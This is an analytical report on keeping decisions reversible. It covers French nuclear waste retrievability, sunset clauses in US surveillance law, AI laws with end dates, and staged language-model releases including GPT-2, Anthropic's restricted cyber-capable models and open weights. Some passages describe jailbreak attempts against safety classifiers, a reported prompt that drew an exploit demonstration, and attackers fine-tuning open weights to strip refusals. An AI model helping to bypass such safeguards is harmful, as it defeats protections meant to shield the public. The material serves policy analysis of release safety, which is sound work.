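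Most of StocaMine's waste stayed underground despite a legal guarantee of reversibility, while Asse II's waste is supposed to be retrieved even though that site had no such guarantee. The mine's condition and the government's willingness to pay seem to have mattered more than the original promise. Both sites were old salt or potash mines, already weakened by excavation, whereas Andra would dig Cigéo in undisturbed clay specifically for waste disposal and keep track of standard packages. That makes retrieval from Cigéo far more practical, at least before closure. Even so, retrieval would be only a technical reversal and could not undo any harm that a leak or fire had already caused.

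### Whether the promise won consent

The requirement affected the project more clearly than public opinion. During a public debate in 2013, participants complained that retrievability was vague, and a panel of citizens afterwards asked for trials under real conditions before any final commitment. In 2014, Andra adopted the pilot phase and wrote a clearer definition of retrievability. But opponents still march at Bure. The 2026 inquiry commission attached two reservations to its approval, and Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026) reports that the commission wanted stronger parliamentary control over the pilot phase and the reversibility reviews. Part of the argument has therefore moved from whether burial should be reversible to who will ensure its reversibility.

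Some of the government's decisions have added to the distrust. Residents had expected the inquiry in autumn 2026, but the government brought it forward without consulting them and held it locally, against the advice of the national committee on nuclear transparency. Amblard and Salmon's evaluation appeared only when the inquiry was half over.

Work at Bure has continued since the underground laboratory opened in 2000, whereas the protests of 1990 stopped Andra altogether. Reversibility may explain some of the difference, but the area also receives money. The two neighbouring departments each have a public development body with €30 million to spend, and Andra promises 2,000 construction jobs. Opponents accuse Andra of buying consent. Amblard and Salmon found that people within about 50 kilometres follow the project closely and that most of the country is indifferent, which could also explain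 why opposition has not stopped the work.

Sweden is a rough comparison. Its law does not require buried spent fuel to remain retrievable, yet in 2020 the council of Östhammar, which could veto the project, voted to accept a repository at Forsmark. Many people there already lived and worked beside a nuclear power station, so they may have trusted the industry more than the farmers around Bure do. A promise of reversibility may matter most to people who lack that trust, but they are also the least likely to believe it.

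## Surveillance and AI laws that expire unless renewed

Cigéo's reversibility depends partly on votes that French politicians will hold decades from now. Lawmakers who are unsure about a new power can use a simpler device, a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless they vote to keep it. Since 2001, the U.S. Congress has put sunset clauses on two sets of disputed surveillance powers. By 2026 these powers had reached eighteen expiry dates in total, enough to see how often lawmakers let a power end when doing so requires no action.

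### How an end date changes the default

A permanent power continues until the House, the Senate and the president all agree to end it, while a power with a sunset clause expires unless all three agree to renew it (ignoring veto overrides). Suppose each has a 70 percent chance of supporting a power, independently of the others. All three would oppose it only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³), so a permanent power would nearly always survive. All three would support it 34 percent of the time (0.7³), so a temporary power would usually expire. In practice the three influence one another, which makes the difference smaller.

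A review clause, which requires someone to study a law by a set date, is weaker than a sunset clause because the law stays in force even if nobody acts on the findings. Andra, for example, must review Cigéo's reversibility rules every five years. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation, including periodic review, as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technologies keep changing. Review and sunset clauses work better together, because a review can give legislators the information they need to vote on renewal.

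When a law expires, its effects rarely end all at once. *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, a guide written before the first American deadline, explains that the law would return to its earlier form but that agencies could still use the expired powers in foreign intelligence investigations already under way. Expiry also does not by itself erase the information agencies have collected.

### The PATRIOT Act, 2001 to 2020

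Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made fourteen of them permanent. Two others kept an end date, along with a provision from 2004:

- Section 206 allows "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones.
- Section 215 allows a court to order anyone to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation.
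- The "lone wolf" provision allows surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect without evidence of a link to a foreign group.

Most of the dates below come from Liu's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021). The date of the second extension of 2006 comes from the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2006).

| Expiry date | What Congress did | What had newly come to light |
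|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended for five weeks | Evidence from more than twenty hearings, and a press report of wiretapping without warrants |
| 3 February 2006 | Extended for five weeks | Little |
| 10 March 2006 | Made fourteen provisions permanent and extended three to the end of 2009, with new safeguards | Little |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended for two months | An inspector general's reports on the use of section 215 |
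| 28 February 2010 | Extended for a year | Little |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended for three months | Little |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended for four years | Little that the public could see |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then restored them to December 2019 with new limits | Edward Snowden's leak, an oversight board's report and a court ruling |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended for three months | The end of a troubled phone-records programme |
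| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse | Serious errors in the FBI's applications for wiretaps |

Congress extended section 215 four times between 2009 and 2011 while the public did not know its main use. Since 2006, a secret court had allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under that section. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that people would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. An oversight board then found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference, and Congress ended bulk collection at the next deadline. The sunset clause gave lawmakers an occasion to use this information, but the public learned of the programme only through a leak.

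The final lapse was partly due to a failure to agree on reforms. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the House passed a three-year extension in March 2020 without letting a committee revise it or members amend it on the floor. The Senate later passed a different version, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House dropped the bill. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the three provisions as expired. Without section 215, the government returned to an older power that covers only the records of transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and car rental firms. This is a real reversal, although it came more than eighteen years after the original law.

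### Section 702 and the lapse of 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows agencies to collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a court order for each target. Its forerunner, a 180-day law passed in 2007, expired in February 2008. Congress passed Section 702 in July 2008 with an end date and set a new one at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

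The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When Americans communicate with a target, the agencies collect those messages, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports that FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for protesters, journalists and campaign donors.

| Expiry date | What Congress did | What had newly come to light |
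|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed for five years, unchanged | A brief official admission that some collection had been unconstitutional |
| 31 December 2017 | Extended for about three weeks | Snowden's documents and an oversight board's report |
| 19 January 2018 | Renewed to the end of 2023, with rules for searches | Little |
| 31 December 2023 | Extended to April 2024 in the annual defence bill | The FBI's improper searches |
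| 19 April 2024 | Renewed for two years, with new limits and new powers | Little |
| 20 April 2026 | Extended for ten days | A fall in FBI searches, and reports of a critical court ruling |
| 30 April 2026 | Extended for six weeks | Little, because the ruling was still secret |
| 12 June 2026 | Let the power lapse | The president's choice of a new intelligence chief |

Republican leaders tried in April 2026 to renew the surveillance power for five years, and then for the 18 months that Trump wanted. Both votes failed, and Congress settled for ten days, according to Michigan Public's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) reports that Wyden held up the second extension until two Senate leaders agreed to ask the government to publish, within 15 days, a ruling that the surveillance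 court had made in March. Wyden said the court had found "major compliance problems". The extension therefore gave lawmakers time to learn something specific, which is what option value requires. But the government had still not published the ruling when the power expired.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while he was in line for the job. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House rejected a three-week extension on 11 June by 218 votes to 198. The most important new information was who would hold the power, which no earlier study of the programme could have provided.

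The lapse has changed little so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and companies must still comply. The court approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

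Congress may restore the power before then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by senior Democrats to renew it before newly elected members arrive, while Wyden and others hold out for a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to renew it through the annual defence bill. The question was still open in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

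### Why Congress usually renews

Across the two records, Congress extended the powers sixteen times, and twelve of those extensions changed only the expiration date. Nine lasted less than four months. The powers lapsed three times, once for a single day. If each renewal had had only a 34 percent chance, as in the earlier example, the powers would have lapsed on most of the eighteen expiration dates.

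A supposedly temporary surveillance power can become harder to give up as agencies come to depend on it. The U.S. government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The figure probably overstates how much would be lost if the power lapsed, since agencies could get some of the same information with individual orders.

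Politicians also expect to be blamed if an attack follows a lapse, while few voters will notice the harm from one more renewal. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, asked in June why Congress would "roll the dice" on a matter of life and death.

Deadlines add to the pressure by leaving little time for debate. Congress has repeatedly put extensions into defence and spending bills that members could hardly reject over surveillance alone. A sunset clause may also help a power become law, because doubtful members can tell themselves that the vote is not final. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills from the 2007–2008 Congress and found that a sunset clause made a bill more likely to pass, so some of these powers might not have become law without one.

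Defenders of sunset clauses reply that a clause has worked if the law is renewed with reforms. Congress has made most of its changes to Section 702 at renewal, and the 2024 law contained more than 50 reforms, according to a fact sheet from Himes. FBI searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But they had already dropped by about half in 2023, before the law passed, and Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches. The 2024 law also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help, and added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects of collection. Supporters of a power, as well as its critics, can use a forced vote to change the law.

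### Temporary laws elsewhere

Starting with Colorado in 1976, 36 American states passed laws that would close government agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that a third of these states had repealed or suspended the system. Texas kept its version and has abolished more than 90 agencies since 1977, but it moved the work of over half of them to other bodies.

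Emergency powers can last much longer than promised. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 for six months, then kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. Canada let two police powers from its 2001 anti-terrorism law expire in 2007, when the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them, but restored them in 2013. The US Congress let the law on independent prosecutors lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire for good in 1999, after prosecutors had investigated officials from both parties.

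These cases are not a reliable guide to how often temporary laws end, because legislatures choose which laws to make temporary. They suggest that a power is most likely to lapse when it has lost influential supporters. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws help legislators respond to new risks by letting them gather information before making a longer commitment. The surveillance record only partly supports his argument, because much of the relevant information was secret when Congress voted.

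### End dates in AI law

In 2024 Utah passed one of the first American AI laws, which was set to expire a year after it took effect. The law created an office that can give companies temporary relief from state rules while they test AI products, and it required businesses to tell customers in some situations that they were dealing with AI. In 2025 legislators moved the expiry date to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure requirement. If they let the law expire, the office will close and the law's requirements for businesses will end.

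A 2023 French law for the Paris Olympics let police use software to scan camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, but only until March 2025. An official evaluation found that the software did some tasks well but was bad at others, including spotting abandoned bags. Parliament still tried to extend the experiment, but the constitutional court struck down the extension because it had little to do with the bill that contained it. A later bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics proposed continuing the experiment until the end of 2027. Letting the permission expire would stop the scanning but leave the cameras in place.

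An end date can also be too distant to preserve much reversibility. In 2025 the U.S. Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The states would have regained their power when the ban expired, but only after companies and the public had spent a decade building habits around unregulated systems. Winter and Bullock (2026) add in *Radical Optionality* that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so an early repeal would have been unlikely.

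Other AI laws rely on review. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Such definitions can quickly become outdated. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. But the department's recommendations don't change the law on their own, and legislators can ignore them.

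### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a different way to keep choices open. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate competently if it proves necessary. Winter and Bullock's colleague Mackenzie Arnold presented the idea in an earlier talk as an alternative to both doing nothing and writing detailed rules today, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Radical Optionality* (2025).

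The proposal assumes that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, that governments will have to oversee so powerful a technology, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. Winter and Bullock would have governments:

- require AI companies to report on their models and safety measures, and later to accept audits;
- protect employees who reveal serious dangers;
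- test models and hire more technical experts;
- help companies protect model weights from theft; and
- write flexible rules, including some that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost companies very little. A proposed federal reporting rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the approach is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being useless, a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify it many times over.

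This argument applies the version of the rule that puts a value on keeping options open, and it sets that value very high. Like other estimates of option value, it is weak because nobody knows how much a given measure would improve the outcome. It would also justify almost any measure, so it does not help governments choose between them, and they have to choose because experts and political attention are limited even if money is plentiful. Winter and Bullock recognise that some options are dangerous to create. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents, the same fear that led Democrats to let Section 702 lapse.

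People who want binding rules sooner mainly reply, following Collingridge's dilemma, that while governments gather information, businesses and public offices come to depend on AI and the industry gains money to resist regulation. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a group of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light rules.

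Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a danger is real, and a rule that costs 20 brings a benefit of 40 if it is. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 40 − 20 = 4. Waiting to learn whether the danger is real, and acting only if it is, is worth 0.6 × (40 − 20) = 12, ignoring any harm in the meantime. But if growing dependence raises the cost of the rule to 35, waiting is worth only 3. If the cost stays at 20 but lobbying leaves only a one-in-four chance that the legislature can still pass the rule, waiting is also worth 3. Either change makes acting now the better choice.

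Winter and Bullock partly answer this by calling for preparation to start immediately, and they point out that regulations can also be hard to undo. They attribute many deaths from air pollution to excessive regulation of nuclear power. They argue against the ten-year ban by citing the difficulty of passing laws in Congress, but that difficulty applies equally to the rules they would leave until later. Rules that take effect automatically when a model passes a danger threshold would help most, because lobbyists would need a new vote to stop them.

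Another possibility is to pass a binding AI safety rule now with an end date. Sunset clauses have rarely ended surveillance powers, which spy agencies want to keep, but AI companies would often want a safety rule to end. Because a sunset clause favours whoever gains from a failed renewal vote, it could easily end such a rule.

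## Language models released in stages, and open weights

An AI developer can keep a release reversible without any law by choosing who gets a new model and in what form. If it runs the model on its own computers and lets a few organisations use it over the internet, it can cut them off at any time, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run and alter the model indefinitely. In 2019 OpenAI combined the two approaches in an unusual way by publishing the weights of one language model in four steps, starting with the smallest version.

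### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word using 8 million web pages, and the model could write passable paragraphs on familiar subjects about half the time. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would publish only a much smaller version because people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong one. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would, and that the delay would give people time to discuss what to do. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers found this prudent and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

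In May, OpenAI followed this decision with a plan to publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. Meanwhile, it would share the two largest privately with research partners.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the published version | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Its own tests and samples |
| May | 355 million | People had found many good uses for the smallest version, and other groups could already train something similar to the next |
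| 20 August | 774 million | More than five groups said they had replicated GPT-2, and readers found its news stories almost as credible as real ones |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and others had published larger models |

In a Cornell University survey, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI reported that in a later survey, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest version 6.91. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to write propaganda.

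OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text. If machines wrote 1 in every 100 posts on a website, a detector that judged 95 percent of both human and machine posts correctly would be wrong about five in six of the posts it flagged. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 written by machines and 495 of the 9,900 written by people. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time.

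Most of these findings did not depend on publishing anything. OpenAI could have withheld every version while its partners used private copies to survey readers, write propaganda and test detectors, and it could have learned how quickly others could copy the model just by waiting. Only publication could show what people did with the model when OpenAI had not selected them. After the first two stages, OpenAI could see that programmers had built a public website for trying the model and a tool that completes computer code. After the third, it could look for abuse of a version whose writing readers already found nearly as credible as the largest one's. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no clear case, which is weak evidence that there was no misuse because spammers don't announce their methods.

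When OpenAI published the third version of GPT-2 on 20 August 2019, nobody had yet released a model as large as the biggest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently been graduate students at Brown University, published a replica of that size, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's restriction had therefore delayed public access to such a model by about six months. OpenAI withheld its own version for another eleven weeks, explaining that it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (Synced, 2019) describes the eventual release.

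It is hard to see what could have stopped the last stage by then. In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plan, but not how bad they would have to be. The propaganda experiment did not change the plan. The credibility scores made OpenAI more willing to proceed, because the final version's 6.91 was barely higher than the 6.72 of the version it had already published. The rise from the May version was more than four times as large. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can make a large total change without any single release looking risky.

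Each stage was also permanent, since OpenAI could not take back weights that people had downloaded. A veto on irreversible choices would have blocked even the first stage. Staging made each permanent step smaller, as Collingridge advised, but the only choice it preserved was whether to take the next step.

### Claude Mythos and the selected few

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from public use altogether. He noted that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of a general worry, whereas Anthropic was worried about a specific danger. Anthropic also kept the weights to itself and ran the model as a service, so it could undo every stage of the release.

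Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to the model to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. All of them were to find and repair software flaws before other companies had similar models. Anthropic stated in the model's technical documentation that its safety policy had not required it to restrict access, so it could lift the restriction whenever it chose.

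| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5, with strong safeguards) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5, with fewer) |
| 12 June | No customers, for either of the new models |
| 26 June | Selected American organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |
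| November | The public (Fable 5.2) and vetted organisations (Mythos 5.2) |

Anthropic planned to widen access once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and to test those safeguards first on a less capable model. In its announcements, it described the goal as safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, but it did not give a numerical threshold for success.

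The restricted stage mostly taught Anthropic about the pace of software repair. On 22 May it reported that the model had found serious flaws, more than ten thousand across Anthropic and its partners, faster than people could check and repair them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had so far fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. These findings were useful for deciding how fast to add partners, but they could not show whether safeguards would hold once the public had access. Anthropic relied on paid testers and outside institutes to assess that.

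In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. His first point is hard to reconcile with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. His second point is stronger, because although Anthropic had a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, the secrecy also left outsiders unable to check much of what was learned from this stage of the release.

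Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later, probably because it settled for less precise safeguards. It had described the difficulty in June as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were deliberately imprecise. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passed them to an older model. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short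 trial.

### Three weeks without Fable

The public version had been available for three days when the US government intervened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order on 12 June barred foreign nationals from both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the government feared people could get around the safeguards, but the government's letter gave no details.

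The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

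This was a real reversal, and it was technically easy. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 after releasing its weights. But recalling a model already in use can be very disruptive. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access for almost three weeks over a weakness that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. Switching the model off also could not take back any code or knowledge of flaws that users had already obtained from it.

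The two sides had not agreed beforehand on what sort of jailbreak would justify a recall. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun to draft a standard that would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it needs and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably score low on the first criterion. If such a standard had existed in June, the government might have asked for a new classifier and left the model running.

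Anthropic found it much easier to loosen a restriction than to recover from a recall. It launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by "weeks or months". In August it retrained the classifier, which cut these blocks by about 85 percent. Starting with a broad block let most people use the model in the meantime, though most of the disruption fell on biologists.

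The public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model with safeguards. The version with fewer safeguards has stayed restricted for eight months, and Anthropic still limits the newest one to vetted security teams and life scientists (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

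### Why a stage needs a test that can fail

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Releasing it would bring a benefit of 10 if it is safe and do harm of 50 if it is not. Immediate release therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Adding a preliminary stage would cause a delay, which counts as a loss of 1.

| What the developer does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Releases at once | 4 |
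| Holds a stage, then releases whatever it finds | 3 |
| Holds a stage whose test catches half of all dangerous models, and stops if the model fails | 5.5 |
| Holds a stage whose test catches all of them, and stops if the model fails | 8 |

A stage that cannot change the decision only adds delay. The test doesn't have to be very good. With these numbers, it only has to catch more than a fifth of dangerous models to make the stage worthwhile. This assumes that the test never stops a safe model. If it sometimes did, it would have to catch a larger share of the dangerous ones. The developer also has to be willing to act on a failure, which is easier to ensure if it writes down what counts as failure before competitors and customers put pressure on it to release the model.

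One important exception is that a stage can reduce the harm itself by giving other people time to prepare. If software companies used the delay to repair enough flaws to halve the damage, the value in the second row of the table would rise from 3 to 5.5, as much as it would with a test that catches half of all dangerous models. Project Glasswing had this purpose, so it could be worthwhile even if nothing the partners found would have stopped the general release. GPT-2's stages had less of this value because readers could not use the delay to protect themselves against convincing generated text, although it did give researchers time to work on detectors.

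### When a pilot beats waiting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a pilot and waiting in a single model. The model describes companies deciding whether to adopt AI, but a lab deciding whether to release it faces much the same three choices.

In the model, a firm's gain from AI is its own skill at using the technology, *k*, multiplied by the quality of the technology, *m*. Full deployment has a sunk cost *I*. A firm that waits sees how good the technology has become and then deploys only if *km* is more than *I*. A pilot costs *p*, earns nothing directly and raises the firm's skill by ℓ before the same decision. The pilot is better than waiting if

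p < δ × E[max{(k + ℓ)M − I, 0} − max{kM − I, 0}]

where *M* is the future quality of the technology, which is still uncertain, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the expected improvement in the later decision. In Tewari's example *k* is 0.8, ℓ is 0.4 and *I* is 2. Without a pilot, deployment pays only if quality reaches 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. With one, it pays from 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67.

Full deployment starts earning immediately, but the installed system captures only a share of later improvements. Tewari calls a system modular if that share is large, because its owner can replace the AI model without rebuilding everything around it. Today's quality is 1, and the pilot costs 0.12.

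| Expected future quality | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the second row, the pilot is better than waiting as long as it costs the firm less than about 0.22. The third row differs only in how well the system can absorb improvements, and immediate deployment is the best option there by a wide margin. In the first row, little progress is coming and the pilot is the worst of the three options, so a small start is not always a prudent compromise.

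Tewari's numbers are illustrative, and two of his assumptions limit how well his model applies to releases. The firm knows beforehand exactly how much it will learn from a pilot, whereas a lab runs a restricted stage largely because it does not know what users will do. The firm also bears all the costs, so the model leaves out people whom a released system might harm. His practical advice is more applicable. He asks what the firm will learn that stays useful once the underlying model changes, and which observable conditions will lead the firm to move from the pilot to full deployment or end it. He warns that without such conditions, a pilot can become a permanent expense. Anthropic's work on classifiers would pass the first test, because the company applied the same kind of safeguard to later models.

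### Patches, pivots and silence

A test also depends on who controls the results. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a lab that knows more about its product than the public does. The product's condition, which combines technical quality and reputation, drifts up and down at random. The lab can reset it with a patch or a pivot. A patch, such as a small adjustment to an existing model, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new underlying model, costs more and is harder to undo. The lab also controls how often it publishes noisy evidence about the product's performance and safety. Buyers adopt the product once their estimate of its condition passes a certain level.

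Buhai proves that the lab's best strategy is to do nothing while the product's condition stays within a band, patch when it falls to the lower edge, and pivot when it rises to the upper edge. If controlling publication is cheap enough, the lab also briefly stops publishing around the point of decision, so that no stray result moves public opinion. The model predicts that labs publish less evidence shortly before a major release and then a burst of it on release day.

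If this is right, outsiders get the least new information just before the lab takes its least reversible step. A regulator who wanted one stage of release to inform the next decision would then need results on a fixed schedule, or direct access to the language model. In Buhai's version the lab announces its silence, so the silence is not by itself a sign of bad news. However, the lab maximises its own value, and Buhai's model leaves out the people a bad release would harm.

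The release of Fable 5 fits only part of this pattern. The classifier that Anthropic added in June was a patch in Buhai's sense, quick to train and easy to adjust. But the pattern also includes silence beforehand, and Anthropic published substantial updates 18 days and one week before the launch. One release is not enough to test the prediction, so Buhai proposes testing it on the release notes and safety reports of many developers.

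### Publishing weights for good

Releasing a model that the lab hosts itself is not fully reversible either. Users keep its outputs, and competitors can "distil" it by training their own models on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic built one of Fable 5's classifiers to block such attempts, because a copy might reach the public without any safeguards. But the lab can still change or stop the original, which it cannot do with a model whose weights are open.

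In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 for more safety tests, saying that nobody could pull the weights back once they were released. OpenAI published the models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August. It acknowledged in their documentation that determined attackers could fine-tune them to remove their refusals or to make them better at causing harm, and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

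Because a determined attacker could remove the models' refusals, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested the models without them in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Acting as a well-equipped attacker, they trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High", at which a model needs strong protections before release. It generally performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered as a service and had rated below High. In biology it slightly outperformed existing open models, but not by enough to greatly change what was available.

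This was a better test than OpenAI had set for GPT-2. It measured the capabilities that the release would give other people, and it had a definite threshold that the model could have crossed. It also suits the priced version of the rule. OpenAI could not recall the weights once they were released, so it tried to establish beforehand that it was unlikely to need to. However, the test covered only the attackers of August 2025. The weights will remain available to later attackers, who will have better training methods and better tools to combine with the model. A developer therefore needs the model to fall well below the threshold, but it is hard to know how far below is enough.

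Safeguards for open models remain weak. The International AI Safety Report (February 2026) concluded that people can remove them more easily than those of hosted models and can use open models where nobody is monitoring them. It also recognised that open models have considerable benefits for research and business. One promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to unlock. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a question, and they were far smaller than the leading systems.

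### The case for openness

Users who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using it because the developer cannot recall them. Companies outside the United States that relied on Fable 5 in June could not keep it running, however good their reasons, whereas a company with a downloaded model would have been unaffected by the order. The same applies when a developer retires a model that people depend on. Open weights shift the choice of whether a model stays available from the developer to everyone else, so whether they count as the reversible option depends on whose choices matter. The permanence of the release is also a benefit in itself, as a child's saved sight was in the accounts of Golden Rice.

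Open weights have other advantages. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a supplier. By contrast, Anthropic generally keeps a record of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Researchers can examine the weights for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. When many people hold a model, no single company or government decides who may use it.

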